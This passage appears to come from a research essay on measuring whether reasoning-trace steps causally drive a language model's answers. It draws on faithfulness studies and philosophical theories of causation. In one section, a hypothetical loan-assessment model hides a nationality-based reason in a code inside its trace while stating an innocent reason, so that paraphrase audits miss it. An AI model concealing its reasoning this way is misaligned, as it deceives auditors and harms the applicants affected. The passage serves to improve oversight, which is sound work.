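| Paraphrase the trace | Plain content | Still 102 | The model did not use a hidden code | The model used a hidden code |

In the truncation test, when further steps stop changing the answer, Lanham and colleagues infer that it was already inevitable. In the parallel version, the answer 102 is inevitable after step A, but the model still uses step B when it has both. The result also depends on the order of the steps, because if the model had written B first, A would have counted as post-hoc, although the two steps have the same role.

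Truncation can also make an unused step look used. Suppose the model answers from the latest result in its trace and uses an earlier one only if that result is missing. With the full trace, it uses B and not A. If a researcher cuts the trace before A, the model does not answer 102, but if the cut falls between A and B, the model uses A and answers 102. By this test, A counts as used and B as unused, which is the reverse of what happened in the original run.

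*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* provides some evidence that standard text-editing tests tend to overestimate how much written steps affect the answer, particularly on easier examples. It compared these tests with a method that replaces the network's internal activity at the words of each step with activity from a run on an altered problem. However, this method also looks for a change in the answer after altering a step, so a backup could lower its count of used steps too.

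Truncation shows what a reader can discard more reliably than it shows what the model used. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly reasoning models favoured each answer as their traces grew. They usually found a sharp change, often within a single step, from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance. They call the later steps "epiphenomenal", a philosophical term for things that have no effects. This result does not justify the term, because a model can use a step it doesn't need.

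Ye and colleagues make a similar claim about steps beyond their reasoning horizon. They found that the network's internal states still tracked the logic of the task at those steps, and they call this "a representational echo without causal force". But they acknowledge that a low score for a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

In an added-mistakes test, a researcher might change step A to say that 7 × 6 = 49, which brings its total to 109, and delete everything after it. The model then computes 20 × 6 − 3 × 6 and answers 102. The backup is this new calculation, which the model writes after the researcher changes step A.

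In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind. They took traces that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted the later steps and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the alteration led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU's exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They conclude that "on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning".

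The results show that answers to easier questions depend less on any one step. But the model might have used its steps just as often on easy tasks and been better at repairing them. When Jia and Mu made numerical changes to harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the changes led to wrong answers, compared with 3.9% for similar changes to the grade-school problems. The type of alteration is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but repair still might, because harder calculations are also harder to repair.

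Altering a step a quarter of the way through a trace led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a step three-quarters of the way through. Jia and Mu interpret this as evidence that later steps have less causal influence, though they attribute part of the drop to there being fewer steps left to write. Later steps also follow more intact text, which the model can use in place of the altered step.

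Jia and Mu divide the runs that kept the correct answer into two groups. In "silent bypass", the model continues with the correct reasoning as if the altered step were not there. In "self-correction", it points out the problem, for example by writing that the question gives 3, not 7. They say that in both cases "the written CoT did not causally determine the output". But a model that corrects a step has evidently processed it, and its answer may come from the correction. Even after a silent bypass, the new text can contain the correct working.

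Their automatic labels for how an answer survived are also much less reliable than their results on whether it survived. A language model sorted the runs, and it classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the 15,336 surviving answers as silent bypass, depending on its instructions. Human labellers were much more consistent. Two people who independently labelled 500 runs agreed on 97.4% of them, and they classed many of the supposed corrections as silent bypass.

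Training a model to check its work can make this test less informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, gave wrong answers after only 2.7% of the alterations on MMLU, although it was less accurate than Gemma on the unaltered questions. Jia and Mu attribute its low error rates to its habit of checking its own work. If they are right, a model that checks its reasoning can look less reliant on that reasoning than one that doesn't. The comparison is rough because they used only the longer DeepSeek traces.

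A model's own mistakes support a somewhat stronger inference. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses traces in which a model writes a wrong step and still gives the right answer, without mentioning a correction. It takes these silent corrections as a sign of computation beyond the written steps. A wrong step could hardly have produced the right answer alone, so something else must have contributed. But the other written steps may also have contributed, and the model might have used the faulty step if it had been correct.

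**Removing the whole trace.** Now drop the assumption that the model cannot multiply without writing. Let L be 1 if a latent route, running through the network's internal computation, also yields 102. The parallel version becomes

Y = A ∨ B ∨ L.

Editing the trace does not remove L, so the model answers 102 even when both steps are damaged. It would also answer 102 if it ignored the trace and relied on L alone, or if it read the answer from step A and would calculate internally only when the text failed. Similarly, an accountant who can add in her head may still copy a total from her calculator. Taking the calculator away would show that she can manage without it, but not whether she used it the first time.

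In a paraphrasing test, a backup can cause the opposite error. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in this test, so a backup that keeps the answer the same can make a trace look more faithful than it is.

Suppose a model that assesses loan applications rejects an applicant because of her nationality. It records this reason in the wording of its reasoning trace, using a code that it can read but people cannot. It also writes openly that her income is too low, which would have been enough for a rejection. Paraphrasing the trace destroys the code but keeps the remark about income, so the model rejects her again. An auditor who infers from the unchanged decision that the model used no hidden code will miss the reason on which it acted.

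Let H stand for the hidden code and C for the plain content. The model uses C only if H is missing, so H corresponds to step A and C to step B in the preemption equations. Paraphrasing sets H to 0 and leaves C at 1, so the model uses C and the decision stays the same. The test would detect a code that the decision depended on, but it can miss a code the model used when the plain content would also have been enough.

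Lanham and colleagues conclude only that the wording is unlikely to encode information responsible for the gain in accuracy. Stable accuracy after paraphrasing is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that the model uses no code at all. Their procedure also allows a second kind of backup, because the original model writes the rest of the trace after the paraphrased opening and could put the code into the new sentences.

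### What probabilities can add

One reply is that these mistakes come from scoring answers as simply changed or unchanged, and that probabilities would reveal a step's partial contribution.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, make the case for probabilities in a related test, which inserts a word into a question and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. With two possible answers, a yes-or-no score counts a shift from 49% to 51% as an effect and ignores a shift from 1% to 49%. They instead measure the total variation distance,

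TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the change, and the sum runs over all possible answers x. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to answers that had none before. In one of their examples, Llama 2 judges whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage supports the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" shifts its probabilities by a distance of 0.7.

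Whether this helps with a backup depends on how the two causes combine. The table below gives three invented cases for the 17 × 6 trace. The number in brackets is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering 102.

| How the steps combine | Neither step | One step | Both steps | Drop when one of the two is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3 to the log-odds | 12% (−2) | 73% (1) | 98% (4) | 25 percentage points |
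| Each adds 8 to the log-odds | 12% (−2) | 99.75% (6) | 99.9999% (14) | 0.25 percentage points |
| Either adds 8, and the second adds nothing | 12% (−2) | 99.75% (6) | 99.75% (6) | None |

The reply works in the first case. The model would still answer 102 after losing a step, so a yes-or-no test would show no effect, but the probability of 102 falls by 25 percentage points. If the only outcomes are "102" and "anything else", the total variation distance is 0.25.

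In the second case, one step already makes the model almost certain, so the other can hardly raise the probability further. The logarithm of the probability also changes by only about 0.0025. The log-odds still show the contribution, falling from 14 to 6. If the model had only two options, the log-odds would equal the margin that Ye and colleagues use, and damage to step B would score 57 on their measure. A researcher with access to logits can therefore detect some partial dependence that the probabilities hide.

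In the third case, no scale helps, because one step alone has the same effect as both together. The preemption version gives the same figures, since the model gets its full 8 from step A when A is intact and from step B when A is not. So flat confidence is weak evidence that a step was unused, especially when the confidence is high. The steps that Scalena and colleagues call epiphenomenal come after the model has reached a stable, high-confidence answer, which is when it is hardest to tell a redundant step from an unused one.

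A change in probability can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that raising the chance of an effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for causing it. Billy's throw makes the bottle more likely to break, even when Suzy's rock breaks it first and his does nothing. Surgery can lower a patient's risk of a heart attack and still cause the one the patient has.

A backup step can make an answer more likely overall even though most runs don't use it. Suppose the model ends its trace with a summary sentence that it words partly at random. In 95% of runs, it copies the result of step A into the summary. In the other 5%, it copies from step B instead and gets the result right nine times out of ten. The model then answers 102 in 99.5% of runs. Without step B, it would do so in 95%, so B raises the probability by 4.5 points. Yet the model did not use B in any run where it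 copied the result of step A.

Experiments suggest that continuous scores help, but only to a limited extent. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both models say no, the first because it treats Berlin as the capital and the second because it treats London as the capital. An explanation that names Berlin is faithful only to the first model, so a good metric should give it a higher score for that model. Metrics with continuous scores did this more often than those with yes-or-no scores, but all seven kinds of metric they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. Backups may be part of the reason, because the edit in the main experiments was a statement in the model's prompt, and the model could reach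 "no" from the prompt whatever happened to the explanation.

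## Choosing what the step is compared with

To test whether an answer depends on a step, a researcher has to replace the step with something, even if only a gap. In the 17 × 6 trace, the researcher might delete step A, change its total to 109, overwrite it with dots or reword it. Each edit compares the step with a different alternative, or contrast. An answer can depend on a step relative to one contrast but not another, so two tests of the same step can disagree without either being wrong.

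### Causes with a "rather than"

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake from a shop, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left empty-handed or stolen a Bath bun, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for the coconut cake. Whether the theft made her ill seems to depend on what she would have done instead.

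Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism* (2012), argues that causal claims therefore involve four things rather than two. Their full form is "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*", where c and e happened, and c* and e* are specific alternatives that did not. Roughly, the claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened. By this test, the theft made Suzy ill rather than well if the alternative was to leave with nothing, but not if it was to pay.

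What the effect is compared with matters too. In another of Schaffer's examples, a railway switch has three settings: "express" sends the train to the station quickly, "local" sends it there slowly, and "broken" makes it crash. Choosing "local" rather than "express" causes the passengers to arrive slowly rather than quickly. It does not cause them to arrive rather than crash, since they would have arrived either way.

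Some philosophers deny that causation needs these extra places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Compared with not smoking, moderate smoking causes cancer, but compared with heavy smoking it helps to prevent it. Defenders of two-place causation reply that the but-for test already gives an answer, which depends on whether Jane would still get cancer if she didn't smoke. For a reasoning trace, that reply would make deletion the standard test, and the other edits would need separate justification.

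Contrasts also limit which causal claims can be chained together. Suppose Jones puts potassium salts in a hot fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. It seems wrong to say that the salts caused this second fire. Cei Maslen, another defender of contrastive causation, explains that the salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the second fire started because there was a flame rather than none. The two claims compare the purple flame with different alternatives, so they do not form a chain. It is easy to make the same mistake with a reasoning trace. Even if rewording step A changes the wording of step B, and deleting step B changes the answer, the wording of step A may not affect the answer.

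Some versions compare a cause with several alternatives at once. Weber and De Bal quote an earlier definition of Schaffer's that uses sets of alternatives for both the cause and the effect. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, argues that a causal claim is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. Leaving empty-handed and stealing a bun form a uniform class, because Suzy stays well in both cases. If the class also includes buying the coconut cake, which would make her ill too, the claim that the theft made her ill is no longer well defined.

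Many corruption tests are not uniform in this sense. Suppose a researcher writes ten false versions of step A, and four of them change the answer. Under Northcott's condition, the claim that the original step caused the answer, compared with those ten versions, is neither true nor false. The researcher can still report that 40% of the versions changed the answer. If those four all contained small arithmetic errors and the other six gave absurd totals, reporting the two groups separately would be more informative, and each result would be uniform.

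### Does the truth vary, or only what is worth saying?

People seldom state the contrasts in their causal claims. According to causal contextualism, the contrasts depend on the conversation, so "the theft made her ill" can be true in one conversation and false in another, even when said of the same events. Invariantists hold that the sentence's truth value stays the same and only whether it is appropriate to say varies. An invariantist can accept that the theft was a cause of the illness and add that a doctor has no reason to mention it. Contextualism does not by itself settle whether causation is a two-place relation or a contrastive one. Céspedes and Baumann (2022), in *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, argue that their version is compatible with both views.

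Schaffer objects that the invariantist explanation does not fit how people talk. If a man keeps announcing that the earth is round, his listeners find the remark irrelevant but are not tempted to deny it. But forest rangers will flatly deny that oxygen caused a forest fire and say that lightning did. Schaffer grants that the objection is not decisive.

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, reply that a true sentence can sound false because of what it suggests. "Torturing an innocent person at noon is immoral" is true, but it sounds wrong when "at noon" is stressed, because the stress suggests that torture at other times would be acceptable. On their own account, c is a cause of e if at least one relevant alteration of c would have led to a significantly different outcome, and the complete removal of c always counts as relevant.

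The two views can disagree about whether "step A caused the answer" is true when no contrast is stated. Suppose deleting step A changes the answer but rewording it does not. For Montminy and Russo, the sentence is true, because one relevant alteration is enough. For Schaffer, its truth depends on which contrast the speaker and listeners have in mind. The disagreement disappears once a researcher states both contrasts, because whether an edit changes the answer does not depend on who is discussing it. "Deleting step A left the answer at 102" is therefore a better report than "step A had no causal role".

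Montminy and Russo also warn against mistaking a change in the facts for a change of context. In one story they discuss, a captain shouts "Fire!" to his assistant, and the intended victim hears the shout, ducks and survives. Northcott argues that the shout did not cause the victim's survival if a crowd was already carrying him out of range, but did cause it if a silent signal would have got him killed. Montminy and Russo agree with both verdicts but point out that the two versions describe different events.

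Two faithfulness tests can differ both in what they compare a step with and in how they treat later steps. Suppose one researcher deletes step A and keeps step B, while another changes the total in step A and has the model rewrite everything after it. If their results differ, the different changes to step A may not be the reason, because the second researcher also removed the original step B. To compare the two contrasts fairly, both researchers would have to treat the later steps the same way.

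### Four replacements for step A

The effect of the contrast is easiest to see when the trace contains only step A, 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102, and the model answers immediately after it.

Deleting the step removes its content, its wording and the space it took up. This shows whether the model would have answered 102 with no step there, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "without". In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis notes that the smallest change that prevents an event would put a near-copy in its place, with nearly the same effects. People instead imagine the event removed with nothing like it left behind. Replacing "=" with "equals" technically removes the original sentence, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without one.

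Changing 42 to 49 and 102 to 109 removes a true statement and adds a false one. Either change could alter the answer, so a different answer doesn't show that the model relied on the original step. The edit can show whether the answer follows the number in the step, but only if the researcher records the new answer and not just that it changed. An answer of 109 suggests that the model took its answer from the step, whereas 97 suggests only that the edit disturbed the model.

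Replacing the step with dots removes its content but keeps roughly the same number of tokens. Some recent models answer more accurately when meaningless filler comes before the answer, so a model's answer may depend more on the extra tokens than on the step's content. This is the likely explanation if deleting the step changes the answer but replacing it with dots does not.

Rewording the step keeps its content, as in "Ten sixes are sixty and seven sixes are forty-two, which makes a hundred and two." If the answer changes, either the exact wording mattered or the rewording changed the meaning.

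The table gives the results for four invented models, assuming that changing the numbers leaves any code in the wording intact and that the reworded step is about as long as the original.

| How the model reaches 102 | Delete A | Change total to 109 | Replace A with dots | Reword A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the written total and cannot multiply without one | Not 102 | 109 | Not 102 | 102 |
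| Copies the written total, but would multiply internally if there were none | 102 | 109 | 102 | 102 |
| Multiplies internally, but needs the extra tokens | Not 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Reads 102 from a code in the choice of words | Not 102 | 102 | Not 102 | Not 102 |

Each edit gives a different pattern of changed and unchanged answers. The model in the second row used step A, but only the edit that inserts a false total reveals this, because a latent route supplies 102 when the step is missing. For the model in the third row, deleting the step changes the answer because the model used the step's tokens, even though the step's content has no effect. The change is therefore not evidence that the model followed the arithmetic.

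Published results may disagree for a similar reason. Resck and colleagues' paraphrases changed more answers than their inserted mistakes did. Rewriting a passage and reversing one word in it are different contrasts, so the two tests need not measure a single quantity called reliance.

### The major and the sergeant

Each of these edits compares the step with a single replacement. By 2000 Lewis had concluded that one comparison is too few, partly because of this case. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers, who know they must obey the higher rank if orders conflict, hear both orders and advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept silent, but Lewis judges that they advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's.

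Schaffer discovered this kind of case, which philosophers call trumping. It differs from the rock and assassin cases because nothing needs to interrupt the backup. Billy's rock never hits the bottle, but the sergeant's order may have its full effect inside each soldier's head, so an observer looking for an unfinished process might not find one.

The difference appears when the orders vary. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, but if only the sergeant had shouted it, they would still have advanced. Lewis builds his new theory on such patterns. He calls a slightly different version of an event, or a very similar substitute for it, an alteration. Event c influences event e if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of c (c₁, c₂ and so on) and a range of alterations of e (e₁, e₂ and so on), at least some of which differ, such that e₁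 would have happened if c₁ had, e₂ if c₂ had, and so on. Whether, when and how e happens can then depend on whether, when and how c happens. A cause is an event connected to its effect by a chain of influence.

Suppose that step B is back in the trace, and that the model answers with the total in step A if there is one and otherwise with the total in step B.

| Edit | Total in A | Total in B | Answer |
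|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Delete A | None | 102 | 102 |
| Delete B | 102 | None | 102 |
| Change A | 109 | 102 | 109 |
| Change A again | 96 | 102 | 96 |
| Change B | 102 | 109 | 102 |

Changing the totals in the two steps distinguishes between them, which deletion does not do. Repeating the change with several totals also strengthens the evidence, because an edit that merely disrupted the model's reasoning would be unlikely to produce 109 after one change and 96 after the other.

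However, changing one total creates a conflict that the original trace did not contain. The experiment shows which step the model follows when the steps disagree, but the model may use both when they agree. Hitchcock (2011) raises a similar doubt about the soldiers in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, arguing that trumping is much more complex than it first appears and that there is little reason to class it as preemption. If the sergeant's order also caused the advance, then the model may also have used step B.

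Varying a step can be informative even when the answer stays the same, if the researcher also examines the text between the step and the answer. A model given "7 × 6 = 49" might write "that should be 42" and then answer 102. If the researcher inserts 48 instead, and the model corrects the 48 before giving the same answer, the later text depends on what the step says, which the final answer alone would not show.

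If removing a step delays the answer, that is also evidence that the step mattered. Lewis discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's proposal that Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the bottle would have broken later without it. Similarly, a model that loses step A might still reach 102, but only after writing out the multiplication again. A researcher can count the extra tokens to show that the step saved the model some work. Lewis would go further and call the step a cause of the answer if it influences the later text and that text influences the answer.

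### How much variation, and of what kind?

One objection to Lewis's theory is that too many things count as influences. Someone who eats dinner before taking poison may die more slowly, so the dinner influences the death, although few people would call it a cause. Even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis answers that people may ignore negligible differences, and that influence comes in degrees. Suzy's throw makes much more difference to the shattering than the planet does.

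Almost any edit to a language model's trace slightly shifts the probabilities of later words, so without a threshold every comma would count as influencing the answer. A researcher can set the threshold by measuring the effect of similar-sized edits to a sentence that should not matter, such as "Let me work this out", and checking whether edits to step A have a clearly larger effect.

It is harder to say how distant an alteration may be. If Billy had thrown before Suzy, the shattering would have been different, and if the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis must dismiss these alterations as too distant while accepting similar alterations to Suzy's throw and the major's order. He offers no measure of distance that would justify treating them differently.

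Step A raises the same difficulty. A model might overlook a total of 103, copy 109 and reject 1,020 as far too large. Counting changed characters does not distinguish 103 from 109, because each differs from 102 by one digit. A researcher could instead use the versions of the step that the model writes when it answers the question many times. This fits Montminy and Russo's view that relevance depends partly on what is statistically normal. But a model that multiplies reliably will almost never write a wrong total, so the researcher would have few natural alterations to test. Whatever range of edits the researcher chooses, fixing it in advance prevents the choice from being influenced by the results.

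Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In his example, Pam is in a room with a single button, and Bob is in a room with a vast switchboard. Pam presses her button while Bob watches, and Vic is electrocuted. Pam caused the electrocution, although the shock is the same however she presses the button. If Bob stands ready to step in, her influence shrinks almost to nothing. Bob could have altered the shock in countless ways, but he didn't cause it. Noordhof's *In defence of influence?* calls Schaffer's discussion ingenious but defective in important places.

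A trace can contain steps like Bob's switchboard. Suppose a model writes "This is a simple multiplication" but does not use the remark. A researcher replaces it with "The correct answer is 109", and the model answers 109. The model now appears to have used the original remark, because the replacement gave it information that the original did not contain. Using replacements with the same kind of content as the original reduces this risk. Schaffer would not accept this as a general defence of Lewis, since he considers it ad hoc to dismiss Bob's possible actions as too distant.

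### When both alternatives lead to 102

Stating the contrast removes an ambiguity, but a backup cause can still make the test give the wrong answer. Suppose a friend had bought Suzy another coconut cake, which she would have eaten if she had left the shop empty-handed. By Schaffer's rough test, her stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed did not cause her to be ill rather than well, even though the stolen cake made her ill. Schaffer says that contrasts need not be paired with such a simple test, and Montminy and Russo acknowledge that their conditions would need revision to cover overdetermination, preemption and trumping.

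Likewise, if steps A and B each suffice for 102, whether step A is present or absent makes no difference to the answer, even if the model used it. Giving step A a false total can reveal that use if the model gives step A priority, as the soldiers do with the major. But if the model checks each total by multiplying internally and rejects any that fails, the answer stays at 102 under all four edits, as it would if the model ignored step A completely.

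Lewis takes a case like this from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain and will take control if he is about to do anything else, but he does what she wants unprompted. Jones would have behaved the same way if his initial brain state had been different, so that state has no direct influence on his behaviour. Lewis still counts it as a cause, through Jones's brain state at a later moment, when the neuroscientist has decided not to intervene and a change in his brain could still make a difference. To copy this reasoning, a researcher would need to intervene after the model had finished checking step A, and that point may lie inside the network, where text edits cannot reach.

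Describing the effect in finer detail sometimes restores its dependence on the step. Without step A, the model may still answer 102, but with lower log-odds or after more text. The comparison then shows that step A affected the model's confidence or speed, but doesn't explain why the answer was 102. If the backup produces the same answer with the same confidence at the same point in the text, the added detail doesn't restore dependence.

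Alternatively, a researcher can delete the backup, step B, and then compare the answers with and without step A. If the answer is 102 only when step A is present, step A can support the answer on its own. But step B was present in the original run, so the researcher still needs a reason to treat a result from the shortened trace as evidence about the full one.

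## Holding the backup fixed while the step is changed

A researcher can test step A without deleting step B by leaving step B in the trace but preventing the language model from using it when step A is damaged. In the preemption version, the model did not use step B on the original run, so the test keeps that fact fixed while step A changes. If the answer is then no longer 102, step A was producing it.

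Philosophers and computer scientists have built this idea into formal definitions of actual causation, which concern what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. The definitions differ over which variables one may hold fixed and at what values.

### Structural equations and interventions

The equations for the 17 × 6 trace are structural equations, and together with their variables they form a causal model of the language model's run. Halpern divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the causal model, and endogenous ones, whose values come from the equations. In the preemption version, A, B, UA, UB and Y are endogenous. The exogenous variables cover whatever led the language model to write both steps correctly, and a particular setting of these variables is called a context.

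Each equation has a direction. UA = A means that damaging step A would have kept the language model from using it, but not that failing to use step A would have damaged it.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. To find what would have happened if the language model had not used an intact step A, we replace UA = A with UA = 0. A stays at 1, UB becomes 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1, and Y is still 1. If no variable affects itself through a loop, the equations have exactly one solution in each context. That assumption suits language models because each word depends only on the text before it.

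### Active routes

An ordinary necessity test damages step A and keeps the text of step B the same, but it lets the language model's use of step B (UB) change. UB goes from 0 to 1 as the model starts using step B, and the answer stays the same.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, holds the backup fixed. In his version of the two assassins, a trainee shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have done so if the trainee had not. Hitchcock holds fixed that the supervisor did not shoot, and considers what would have happened if the trainee had not shot either. The victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot was a cause. Unlike Lewis, Hitchcock does not need an event between the shot and the death, such as the bullet's flight, which is convenient when no text separates a step from the answer.

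A route from X to Z is a series of variables in which each one appears in the equation for the next. The route is active if Z depends counterfactually on X when we hold fixed, at their actual values, all variables that lie on other routes from X to Z but not on this one. One event causes another if an active route connects them in an appropriate causal model.

In the preemption version, one route runs from A through UA to Y, and another runs from A through UA and UB to Y. To test the shorter route, we hold UB at its actual value of 0 and damage step A. UA becomes 0, so Y becomes 0. The route is therefore active, and step A was a cause of the answer. The only route from B runs through UB to Y, so there is nothing else to hold fixed when we test it. Damaging step B leaves Y at 1, so that route is inactive and step B was not a cause.

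Hitchcock's main target is Lewis's assumption that causation is transitive. In one of his cases, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused his survival. Suppose, similarly, that a language model writes "7 × 6 = 49", corrects the 49 to 42, and answers 102. Let E be 1 if the trace contains the error and K be 1 if it contains the correction:

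K = E

Y = ¬E ∨ K.

The correction depends on the error and the answer depends on the correction, so under Lewis's definition the error was a cause of the right answer. But removing the error leaves the answer at 102 with or without the correction, so there is no active route from the error to the answer. A researcher who traces influence from sentence to sentence should therefore not assume that the first sentence in the chain caused the answer.

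Active routes do not help with the parallel version. With Y = A ∨ B, there is no variable between step A and the answer to hold fixed, and Hitchcock accepts that in such cases there is no active route from either cause under his definition. He therefore also offers a looser condition, the weakly active route, in which variables off the route may take values they did not actually have, provided the change would have left every variable on the route as it was. According to Halpern, Hitchcock calls these permitted values the "redundancy range". In the parallel version, damaging step B leaves the answer at 102 while step A is intact, so B = 0 is within the range. With B at 0, the answer depends on step A, and the same reasoning applies to step B.

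In the preemption version, the restriction keeps step B from counting as a cause. Setting UA to 0 would make the answer depend on step B, but it would also change UB from 0 to 1. UB is on the route from step B, so this setting is out of range.

### The three Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a similar definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions have three conditions and differ only in the second. In the formulas below, X = x is the candidate cause, which may involve several variables, and φ is the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means φ is true in causal model M and context u. Square brackets contain interventions, so [X ← x′] φ means φ would be true if X were set to x′.

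AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.

AC3: No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 rules out causes that include unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 does most of the work. In the original definition it has two parts. Divide the endogenous variables into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z. For some such division, some alternative x′ and some values w, both of these must hold:

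AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

AC2(b) requires that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z gives the actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. With the variables in W set to w, changing X must prevent the outcome. Part (b) rules out contingencies that create a causal connection absent from the actual run. With X restored, the outcome must return, even if any of the variables in Z are reset to their actual values.

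Part (b) rules out step B in the preemption version. Under the contingency that step A is damaged, the answer depends on step B, so part (a) holds. But UB was actually 0, and if it is set back to 0 while step A is damaged, the answer is not 102 even with step B intact.

The updated definition strengthens part (b) to deal with a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. Someone loads a colleague's gun, the colleague does not fire it, and a third person loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the colleague had fired and the third person had not. The new condition is:

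AC2(bᵘ) requires that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The outcome must now still occur even if only part of the contingency is in place. If the third person does not fire and the colleague behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so loading the unfired gun no longer counts as a cause.

The modified definition replaces both parts with one:

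AC2(aᵐ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some x′ and some set of variables W whose actual values are w.

The definition now allows variables outside the candidate cause to be frozen only at their actual values. Halpern's reason is that people who blame Suzy and not Billy for the broken bottle point to the fact that her rock actually hit it and his did not. The change also simplifies the definition. Restoring X while everything in W has its actual value reproduces the original run, including the outcome, so the definition needs no separate condition to ensure that the outcome returns.

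In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) admit that freezing variables at their actual values can look ad hoc. They defend it with a loan decision that gender affects both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To isolate the effect through salary, one changes the applicant's gender and freezes the perceived reliability at its actual value. More generally, they describe a cause as something that passes the but-for test when some true fact is held fixed. For step A, the fact held fixed is that the language model did not use step B.

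The table below applies each definition to the 17 × 6 trace.

| Definition | Preemption: A a cause? | Preemption: B a cause? | Parallel: A a cause? | Parallel: B a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No | No |
| Active route | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weakly active route | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Yes | No | Part of one | Part of one |

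The modified definition gives a different result for the parallel version because step B was actually intact, and keeping it intact leaves the answer at 102 when step A is damaged. The answer changes only when both steps are damaged, so the cause is the pair, and each step is part of it. A step that is part of a cause counts as one the language model used.

Halpern also proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three forms of the definition. So if the answer changes when a researcher damages one step, that step still counts as a cause, relative to the chosen replacement. The definitions differ from the but-for test only by adding causes that it misses.

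### How much responsibility each step has

These definitions sort events into causes and non-causes, with no degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score based on the original definition. If X = x is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on X. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

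In the parallel version, a single change, damaging step B, makes the answer depend on step A, so each step has a degree of 1/2. If a latent route was also producing 102, each of the three would have a degree of 1/3. In general, when k independent routes each suffice, each has a degree of 1/k. Basu and Chakraborty's upper limit on necessity is also 1/k, but necessity itself is zero when there are two or more such routes.

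For preemption, step A's score depends on which settings are allowed. UB is actually 0, so holding it there requires no change, and step A has a degree of 1. But when step A is damaged in this setting, the language model does not turn to step B, which is intact, although under the equations it would. Chockler and Halpern concede that the matching setting for the two rocks, in which Billy throws accurately and yet misses, may be unreasonable. If such settings are not allowed, the researcher must damage step B instead, and step A has a degree of 1/2. Step B has a degree of 0 either way.

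A degree of 1/2 measures how close the answer came to depending on a step, not what share of the answer the step produced. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low scores to find redundancy in computer programs. Similarly, a low score for a step the model used indicates that the trace had other ways to reach the answer.

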